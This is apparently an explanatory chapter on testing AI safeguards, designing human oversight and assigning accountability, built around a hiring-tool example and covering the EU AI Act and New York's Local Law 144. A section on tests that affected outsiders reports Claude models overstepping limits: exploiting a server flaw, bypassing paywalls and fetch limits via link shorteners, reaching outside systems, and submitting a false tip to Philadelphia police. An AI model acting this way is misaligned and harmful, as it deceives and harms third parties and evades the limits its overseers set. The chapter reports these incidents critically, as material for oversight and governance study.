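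Defences can look much stronger in their developers' own tests than against attacks designed to beat them. In October 2025 Milad Nasr and colleagues examined 12 published defences, most of whose developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. A low attack success rate is therefore better evidence of robustness if the attackers knew the defence and had time to work on it.

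The effort needed to get round a system's safeguards is often a better measure of robustness than a verdict of "secure" or "insecure". Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2025 that it had got round the safeguards of every system it had tested, but that one model took about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Both models would fail a test that allowed no successful attacks, so the result would not show this large improvement. Models have also become better at following rules when nobody is attacking them. In the 2026 study by Rabanser and colleagues, the newest models broke the rules of the customer-service tasks much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

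### Tests that affected outsiders

Agents need realistic tests, and a realistic test can reach people who never agreed to take part. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites;
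- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies.

The most widely reported case happened on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the message as spam and never forwarded it. The police first learned of it from Anthropic in October.

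Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, "the instructions did not rule out form submissions". A short list of permitted actions, enforced by software, would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because it would have blocked form submissions without anyone having to anticipate them.

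Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. It says the cases had minimal real-world impact. That seems a fair description of the outcome, but in Philadelphia a spam filter did more to limit the impact than any safeguard in the test. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

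More serious incidents had happened before. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test, AISI deliberately provided internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in such tests.

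Finding these incidents was difficult too. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three of the four cases and missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of catching all four known ones, so there may be others that nobody has found.

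Testing the hiring tool could also harm outsiders. If the provider's testers put 3,000 reformatted CVs into an employer's live system, those CVs would compete with real applicants for places on the shortlist, and the tool might send rejection letters to the people whose CVs the testers had borrowed. The testers should use a separate copy of the tool that cannot send email and, on the day of the test, check its logs for outside contact.

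## Designing human oversight

Human oversight means that people watch a system with the knowledge and power to correct, override or stop it. A person who had to approve each form before the model submitted it would probably have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Many laws rely on human oversight to catch errors that testing has missed. Experiments suggest that people are often poor at this job, so an employer can't assume that adding a recruiter makes the applicant-ranking tool safer.

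### Agency and oversight

Many lists put "human agency and oversight" under one heading, but Kowald and colleagues separate the two. Human agency is the broad idea that people should control the important parts of their lives, and that AI should not deceive or manipulate them. Human oversight is narrower and concerns how people supervise a particular system.

An employer that screens job applicants with software can oversee the software without giving applicants agency, and can also do the reverse. If a recruiter reads every file the software rejects and can reinstate anyone, the oversight is thorough, but an applicant who can't correct a mistake in her record has no more agency than before. If the employer instead let applicants see and correct what the software had extracted from their CVs, they would gain agency even though nobody was supervising the software.

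Kowald and colleagues regard agency as harder to verify than oversight, though a lack of agency may be noticeable. An assessor can check oversight by watching whether people follow the procedure.

### Three forms of oversight

| Form | What the person does | Example for the hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves or changes each decision | A recruiter reads each file before a rejection goes out |
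| On the loop | Monitors the system and steps in when necessary | A recruiter watches the daily shortlisting rates and can pause the tool |
| In command | Decides whether and how to use the system | The head of recruitment allows the tool to rank applicants but not to reject them |

Each form of oversight catches different faults. A recruiter in the loop may notice that the software misread one CV, but she will miss the gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates, as would a filter that checks outputs one at a time. Someone who monitors the rates will see the gap at once but miss the misread CV. Neither is in a position to ask whether the employer should be using the tool at all.

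Human oversight of Robodebt failed at more than one level. The department took staff out of the loop by ending their checks of each file, and the officials in command kept the scheme going after tribunals had rejected its debts. Putting reviewers back would have helped many recipients, but reviewers who had to apply the averaging rule would still have raised unlawful debts.

### What the AI Act asks for

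The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the provider's duties. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

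- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

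Neither article requires a person to read each rejection. Article 14 requires confirmation by at least two people only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, with exceptions for police and border work. But the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. An employer that let the tool reject 7,440 applicants a year without human involvement would need to show that an exception applied.

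The Act also sets no standard for how often an overseer must be right. Its rule on over-reliance requires only awareness, and a recruiter can know that she tends to agree with the software and still keep agreeing with it.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

A team of computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and psychologists has tried to define "effective" more exactly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the aim of reducing risk and conclude that an overseer needs four things:

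- **Causal power.** She can change the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her none, and neither does a "reinstate" button that adds applicants to a list no manager reads.
- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose a remedy. A recruiter needs the original CV as well as the score.
- **Self-control.** She can decide on an action and carry it out, which requires attention. Exhaustion undermines it, and so does a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
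- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk.

Their example of a conflict over intentions is a hiring manager whose task is to invite only the best candidates, but who must also correct unfairness in the tool. Her two duties conflict if the only way to correct it is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

Sterz and colleagues say that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. A recruiter whose employer allows her ten seconds per file therefore can't oversee the tool effectively, and on this account she is not morally responsible for what she misses.

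Compared with these conditions, Article 14 has gaps. It barely addresses intentions, since the law mostly judges conduct, and it mentions the system's output but not its input. A recruiter may interpret a score correctly and still make a bad decision because she doesn't know that the software dropped page six of the CV. The article's items also vary in how specific they are, from a concrete stop button to a vague duty to enable "proper" understanding.

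The four conditions are also vague, as their proposers admit, because how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice from research on job design, such as making the work feel meaningful, which it connects to the overseer's intentions. Ensuring that overseers know enough is harder, because employers buy a tool expecting it to judge applicants better or faster than recruiters, and then ask the same recruiters to find its mistakes.

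### How well people correct AI advice

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can make people miss a problem when the system raises no alert, or follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it.

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) found three approaches among 41 policies from around the world.

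| Approach | Policies | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict decisions made "solely" by machine | 20 | A person who approves everything is enough to avoid the rule |
| Require human discretion | 14 | People tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | No policy defines "meaningful", and its usual ingredients rarely improve decisions |

Some of his evidence comes from real-world use. Police in London judged a live face recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they really were. American judges, by contrast, often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

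Green selected his evidence to support an argument, though he mentions a contrary case in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a more systematic test. It pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The effects below are in standard deviations.

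| Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 |
| Person with AI, against whichever did better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 (could be zero) |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | 0.46 |

Two tasks from one study illustrate the last two rows. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. In identifying birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, but people reached 81%, and the two together reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the machine. An employer should therefore find out how well its recruiters judge applicants without the tool before relying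 on them to correct it.

Generative AI has not changed the pattern. In a 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI pairs beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though that finding is exploratory.

These averages vary greatly between experiments, and they measure general performance. An overseer whose job is to prevent rare disasters could lower average accuracy slightly and still be worth having. Where the law or ethics rules out leaving the decision to the machine, a person and machine together should be compared with a person working alone, and they do better in that comparison.

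### Whether overseers correct discrimination

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with recruiters and bankers. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that involved repaying a loan, and they trained models on the results. In the summer of 2023, they asked 1,411 professionals to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. They paid recruiters according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and bankers according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

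Of these professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 had advice from a "generic" model that favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not protect applicants, because professionals followed the generic model, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided without a model somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair model did not, and those using the generic model discriminated against women and Italians. The fair model did not reduce bias over nationality.

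Yet even when the AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. The professionals' decisions therefore lost the accuracy of the advice but still reflected its prejudice.

Choosing a stranger to do sums for a payment of about six euros is not much like hiring a colleague. The interviews that followed were more realistic in showing that participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, the conflict of intentions that Sterz and colleagues describe. Participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers such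 guidance and data on their own performance and possible biases.

Reviewers could make the hiring tool's shortlist less fair without anyone noticing from the totals. The tool shortlists 70% of qualified applicants in both groups. Suppose reviewers reinstate 48% of the qualified applicants it rejects in group A but only 22% in group B. They reinstate 312 people in all, but the share of qualified applicants shortlisted rises to 84% in group A and only 77% in group B.

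### Supervising AI agents

People overseeing an AI agent have more to check than people reviewing a single score. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Accuracy is a poor guide to how much checking an agent will need. The paper cites another study in which two systems differed by only 0.3 percentage points in accuracy when working alone, but to reach 76% reliability, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

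Reviewers can also be confident without good grounds. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective without any visible failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. They ran generic checks that could not have exposed the fault, and some saw evidence of it but misread it. A recruiter makes the same mistake if she confirms that a CV opens and has a score, but never checks the score against the CV.

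One remedy is to involve people earlier. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that someone must supervise agents while they run, because their actions can be hard or impossible to undo and checking only the output misses errors. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) tested an agent that divides its work into steps a user can inspect and change. Users caught errors that a review at the end would have missed. But better displays may not be enough. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new way of showing an agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not more accurate.

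Asking for approval at every step can make human oversight less effective. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, and that over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work.

Users also loosen their supervision by choice. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, new users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, The Decoder reports. Among experienced users the share exceeds 40%, according to jc-aiwiki, while their rate of interrupting the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. People seem to move from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). They may be using their attention sensibly or trusting the agent too much. It is unclear which, because the figures don't show how many errors users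 missed.

A reasonable compromise for an agent that handles applications is to let it sort files without asking and require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a rejection.

### Re-reading the rejected files

Suppose a recruiter spends three minutes re-reading each of the 7,440 files that the hiring tool rejects, 780 of which come from qualified applicants. That takes 372 hours, or about ten working weeks. She catches 40% of the wrong rejections and mistakenly overturns 5% of the right ones.

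| | Tool alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, shortlisted | 1,820 | 2,132 |
| Qualified, rejected | 780 | 468 |
| Unqualified, shortlisted | 740 | 1,073 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 6,660 | 6,327 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,520 | 1,541 |

She reinstates 312 qualified applicants but also 333 unqualified ones, so the total number of errors rises by 21. She does far better than chance, since reinstating 645 files at random would have rescued only about 68 qualified applicants. Errors still rise because correct rejections outnumber wrong ones by more than eight to one, so even a small error rate on them produces many mistakes.

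Let c be the share of wrong rejections she catches and w the share of correct rejections she overturns. Total errors fall only if 780c is greater than 6,660w, so c must be more than about 8.5 times w. If she catches 40% of the wrong rejections, she must overturn less than about 4.7% of the correct ones for total errors to fall.

That calculation treats both errors as equally bad, which they probably aren't. A qualified applicant who is rejected loses a chance at a job, while an unqualified one on the shortlist mainly takes up the employer's time. If a wrong rejection counts twice as much, the limit on w doubles to 9.4% and the review is clearly worthwhile. At 40 euros an hour, the reading costs 14,880 euros, or about 48 euros for each qualified applicant she rescues. Adding an hour of interviewing at the same rate for each unqualified applicant she admits raises that to about 90 euros.

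The employer could also use the 372 hours to have a recruiter read 2,232 files for ten minutes each. Suppose these are the files closest to the cut-off, and they include half of the 780 qualified applicants. If the extra time lets her recognise 70% of those applicants, with the same 5% error rate on the others, she correctly admits 273 people and wrongly admits 92. She helps 39 fewer qualified applicants than before, but her review reduces the total number of errors by 181.

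This plan can miss CVs that the software badly misread, because they may score far below the cut-off, where nobody will look. The employer should therefore also review a random sample of low-scoring files. The employer also needs to check the assumption that half the qualified applicants are near the cut-off.

### Blame, dignity and the power to stop

Green's more serious charge is that human oversight makes bad systems look acceptable. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false face recognition match. The system's suppliers and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators had done poor work, but the chief and the suppliers had chosen to give them such a system.

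Courts can fall into the same habit. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it improves some sentences, which requires changing them.

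An employer could use a reviewer in the same way. It could truthfully say that a recruiter checks every rejection by the hiring tool, even though 468 qualified people remain rejected. An angry applicant would then blame the recruiter instead of whoever gave the recruiter three minutes per file.

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides reducing errors. A person can respond to circumstances that a rule's designers did not foresee, and many people find it degrading to be judged by a machine alone. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a German research institute, found human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. People who want to contest a decision also need someone with the power to change it. Overseers sometimes prevent harm, too. An article in The Parliament Magazine mentions drivers who took over when their autonomous cars were getting into danger, though it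 also calls for compulsory tests of oversight.

These purposes are legitimate, but routine review serves them unevenly. A stranger's three-minute glance does little for an applicant's dignity. An appeal does more, because she can give the reviewer information the software lacked, such as the reason for a gap in her employment. Green objects that a right to human review puts the burden on the person who has already been harmed. This objection is strong in hiring, because most wrongly rejected applicants don't know they have grounds to appeal. Appeals can therefore supplement the employer's own checks but not replace them.

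Green's criticism does little to weaken the case for a power to stop the system. By "human oversight" he means judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular decision, and his evidence is about that kind of oversight. Someone who pauses the hiring tool because it rejected every applicant on Tuesday does not have to be better than the tool at assessing individual CVs.

Green would also keep oversight. He proposes that a government agency first explain in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that any human review works, and then obtain public approval. This amounts to oversight by people in command, with outsiders checking their reasons. A private employer has no electorate to approve its hiring tool, but could give its works council the same evidence.

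The remaining disagreement is over systems that nobody would trust without a reviewer. Green would improve such a system or drop it, which is right if the reviewer is only there to make the system acceptable. But the people who would do the work without a flawed tool are often flawed too. If recruiters working alone would reject more than 30% of qualified applicants, dropping the tool would hurt the people Green wants to protect.

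### Checking the overseers

The override rate is the easiest figure to collect. In the example, the reviewer overturns 645 of 7,440 rejections, or 8.7%. A rate near zero over thousands of files suggests that she is approving rejections by habit, and a sudden fall suggests fatigue or pressure from managers. But a recruiter who reinstated applicants at random could have the same rate, so it can't show whether her decisions are good. Setting a target for the rate would make matters worse, because reviewers could meet it by reinstating anybody.

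The employer can check how good the reviewer's decisions are by adding test cases to the pile of rejections without telling her which they are. Some are the CVs of people who have done the job well, with the identifying details changed. Others are clearly unsuitable files, used to measure how often she wrongly reverses a rejection. If she reinstates 20 of 50 qualified test files, the true share of qualified applicants she catches is probably between 28% and 54%. If she reinstates 80 of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%. Good files should be about as rare among the test cases as in the real pile, roughly one in ten, or she may look harder than usual. The employer must also remove the invented applicants before anyone invites them to an interview.

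Time records show whether reviewers follow the procedure. If the procedure allows three minutes per file but the typical file stays open for 20 seconds, the safeguard is much weaker than the employer thinks. Comparing catch rates on test cases from the first and last hour of the day would show when reviewers need a break.

Sterz and colleagues report that people who practise on a system's actual errors get better at spotting them, but Green notes that training doesn't eliminate automation bias. An attendance certificate is therefore weak evidence of competence, so the employer should run the test cases before training, just afterwards, and again some months later.

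People seem less likely to anchor on a machine's advice if they form their own view before seeing it, although they like systems that require this less. A reviewer who sees only rejected files already knows the tool's decision. Mixing in 500 shortlisted files and hiding the decisions would let reviewers judge each file first, but would take another 25 hours. It would also uncover some of the unqualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.

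Paperwork can bias decisions as well. If a recruiter has to write a report only when she overrules the tool, agreeing is less work. She should give a brief reason either way.

Stopping the tool needs to be rehearsed. Once or twice a year, the employer can give a separate copy of the tool a batch of damaged files and time how long the person on duty takes to notice, pause the tool and send incoming applications to recruiters. If she has to ask the provider to switch it off, the oversight has a fault.

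## Assigning accountability

When the applicant-ranking tool rejects a qualified person, the recruiter can blame the software, the employer can blame the company that sold it, and that company can point out that the employer chose the cut-off score. Accountability means that an identified party must explain and justify its conduct to a body that can judge that conduct and impose consequences.

The political scientist Mark Bovens gave the standard definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He described it as a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify what they did, and a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences. A forum can be a court, a regulator, a customer or a manager. Maranke Wieringa applied this definition to algorithms in a 2020 review of 242 articles. *Accountability in Artificial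 Intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) adds that accountability is possible only if the actor recognises the forum's authority, the forum can question the actor, and the actor's power has limits.

Specifying accountability requires writing down who answers to whom, for what, by which standard and with what consequences. For example, the employer answers to a court for the gap between the two groups' shortlisting rates. The court judges the gap under discrimination law and can award compensation.

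If one of these parts is missing, the others may achieve little. The tribunal that set aside Robodebt debts applied the right standard, but when the department lost a case, it had to give up only that one debt.

### Terms that many lists merge

Responsibility can mean having a duty to look after something or deserving blame when it goes wrong. A programmer may be responsible for the tool's file reader for years without anyone asking her to explain how it works. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or a penalty, and some laws impose it on companies that did nothing wrong. An insurer could settle every claim against the provider without anyone at the company explaining anything. Auditability means that the necessary records and access exist for an outsider to examine the system, even if nobody ever does.

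*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser et al., 2025) merges two of these terms by stating that accountability establishes the liability for decisions based on a system's output. It also places auditability before a system's release and accountability after it. This division is convenient for planning work, but it doesn't always hold. New York City requires an audit every year that a hiring tool is in use, and an employer may have to justify a tool to its works council before buying it.

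When monitoring finds a fault, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues want the company to analyse the incident, reduce the risk and put the redesigned system through a new audit. These steps are sound engineering, but they amount to accountability only if somebody outside the team can demand an explanation and act if it is inadequate.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers doubt that we can fairly blame anyone for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such machines create a "responsibility gap". We normally blame people only for what they could foresee and control. If a machine changes its own rules as it learns, its makers and operators cannot predict its behaviour, so it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow gave the example in 2007 of an autonomous weapon that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmer did not intend the attack, the commander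 did not order it, and punishing the weapon would be pointless.

The problem of many hands is older and can arise without a machine. Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 among public officials, so many of whom contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to find one who is responsible for the result. The same problem arises with the hiring tool, since engineers, a sales team, a head of recruitment and a recruiter all contribute to each rejection.

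Critics reply that people can deserve blame without foreseeing the exact harm. A man who throws bricks off a roof is to blame for the injuries he causes, even if he didn't know whom he would hit. The provider of the hiring tool cannot name the 780 qualified people its software will reject next year, but it knows roughly how many there will be and sells the tool anyway. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap, because our ways of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Involving many people need not reduce each person's responsibility either. If three people could each have prevented an error, each had the full duty to prevent it.

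The law can also make somebody pay without proof of fault, as it often does with the owners of dangerous animals. John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that this leaves a "retribution gap", because people who have suffered a serious wrong often want someone who deserves it to be punished. Compensation also leaves open the four gaps that Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished in 2021, which concern blame, the ability to explain one's actions to others, the public accountability of officials, and people's sense of their own duties.

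Matthias and Sparrow may be right about blame in rare cases where a machine does something of a kind nobody could have anticipated. Accountability is easier to establish, because a company can accept in advance a duty to explain, repair and pay for errors, including surprising ones, and a court or customer can hold it to that. The hiring tool's common errors aren't surprising, and if nobody has to answer for them, the most likely reason is that nobody assigned the duty.

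### One wrongful rejection

The following procedure assigns the duties before anything goes wrong:

1. List everyone who affects the system, from its design to the day it is switched off, including any company that supplies the underlying model.
2. Give each duty to one named role, along with the authority and time to carry it out.
3. Keep logs that connect each result to a software version, the settings and the people involved.
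4. Give the people affected a way to complain to someone who can change the result.
5. Report serious incidents to the provider, its other customers and the regulator.
6. Admit auditors who don't depend on the people they examine and who can choose their own samples.

The EU AI Act will require much of this for the hiring tool from December 2027. Article 17 requires the provider to set out the responsibilities of its management and staff. Under Article 25, an employer that puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it takes on the provider's duties. Under Article 73, the provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days. Such incidents can include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

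Suppose an applicant lists her driving licence on page six of her CV, but the tool's file reader stops after page five. She scores 58, below the cut-off of 65, and gets a letter saying she has no licence. She complains, and the log shows that the software read five of her six pages and that the recruiter who reviewed the rejection had her file open for 20 seconds. When the employer runs all six pages through the tool, she scores 71.

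| Who answers | For what | To whom | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's head of testing | Releasing a file reader without testing it on long CVs | Her own managers, who answer to the employer and the regulator | The provider repairs the reader and warns every customer |
| The employer's head of recruitment | The time allowed for each review, and the lack of a check on page counts | The applicant and, if she sues, a court | The employer reconsiders her application and changes the procedure |
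| The recruiter | Approving the rejection without reading the whole CV | The head of recruitment | Training, or discipline if she ignored a workable rule |

The recruiter's mistake is the easiest to find because her name is in the log. But if the employer expects her to review 180 files an hour, she has only 20 seconds for each, and her manager should be the one to explain the mistake.

The investigation should also cover other applicants. Suppose 400 of the year's files have more than five pages, and the employer runs them again and finds seven other people who missed the shortlist because of the missing pages. If the provider has 50 customers of about this size, the same fault has probably affected about 400 people in total. Only the provider can reach all those employers, so its contract should require it to warn them.

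The job may be gone by the time anyone finds the error, so the employer could offer other redress, such as an interview for the next suitable vacancy, or money. It also needs to have kept the evidence. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before an applicant learns of the fault, so the employer should keep them for as long as she could still bring a claim, and then delete them.

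### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to make employers accountable for this kind of software through Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring and promotion. Each year the employer must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex and race, and must publish a summary. It must also tell applicants that it uses the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

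DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to opt out of the tool. However, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the employer doesn't have to provide an alternative unless another law requires one, for example for a disabled applicant. If the employer offers none, applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

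The audit's main result is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group chosen most often. The hiring tool shortlists 22% of group B and 28% of group A, so group B's ratio is 0.79. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the employer could publish the 0.79 and keep using the tool, though the figure would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

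In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for employers' audits and notices the way a job applicant would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in the city, 14 had published an audit and 12 a notice.

It is tempting to conclude that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. But an employer with no visible audit or notice may:

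- not use such a tool;
- use one without having heard of the law;
- have decided that the law does not cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have had an audit and kept it private;
- send its notices by email or post, as the law allows;
- have put the documents somewhere the students didn't look.

Only some of these are violations, and an outsider cannot tell which applies. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

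Much of it comes from the law's scope. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So it covers a tool whose score gets 40% of the weight when a test and a reference get 30% each, but probably not the same tool when all three count equally. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city, so it had nothing to publish there.

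Most of the employers in the study had hired Cornell University graduates, so the findings provide little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers send only to applicants.

The published audits may be an unusually favourable sample too. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below that level, and that some clients paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Lawyers might well advise an employer not to publish, since a fine from the city could cost less than a discrimination suit.

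In a larger collection of 116 audits published by early November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This looks less favourable than the earlier result, but the two are compatible because each audit reports many ratios.

A more serious problem is that 83% of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. Suppose another 400 people applied through the hiring tool without stating their group, and all of them belonged to group B. If the tool rejected them all, group B's shortlisting rate would be 880 out of 4,400, or 20%. If it shortlisted them all, the rate would be 29%. The impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.71 to 1.04. Under assumptions this extreme, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might be below 0.8. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones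 in sex and race, the share would be 28%.

Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool. The law lets auditors use "test data" when there are too few real applications, and in at least one case the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

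In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department.

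That is a poor result for a law that relies on complaints. If one in 50 of the 780 qualified people whom the hiring tool rejects suspected something and called the hotline, about 16 people would call and four would get through. The Comptroller's findings still do not show how many of the silent employers broke the law, because the findings come from documents that companies had published.

The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts tougher enforcement. The department has a bigger budget, a new research division and a new commissioner with a reputation for aggressive cases.

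More staff will help with complaints and badly done audits but can't fix the weaknesses in the law itself. The law makes the employer responsible but usually not the vendor, which holds the model and most of the data. It also sets no standard that a tool could fail. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, so that applicants wouldn't have to search for them. To reduce null compliance, the city would also need to require employers to register the tools they consider exempt and explain why.

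### Liability, audits and incident reports

The EU's revised product liability directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, including software, without proving that the maker was at fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive could therefore help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic program, but not our applicant, who lost a salary. She would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law.

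The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made it easier to prove fault, but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies contribute to one system (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Parliament is divided over whether to bring such rules back.

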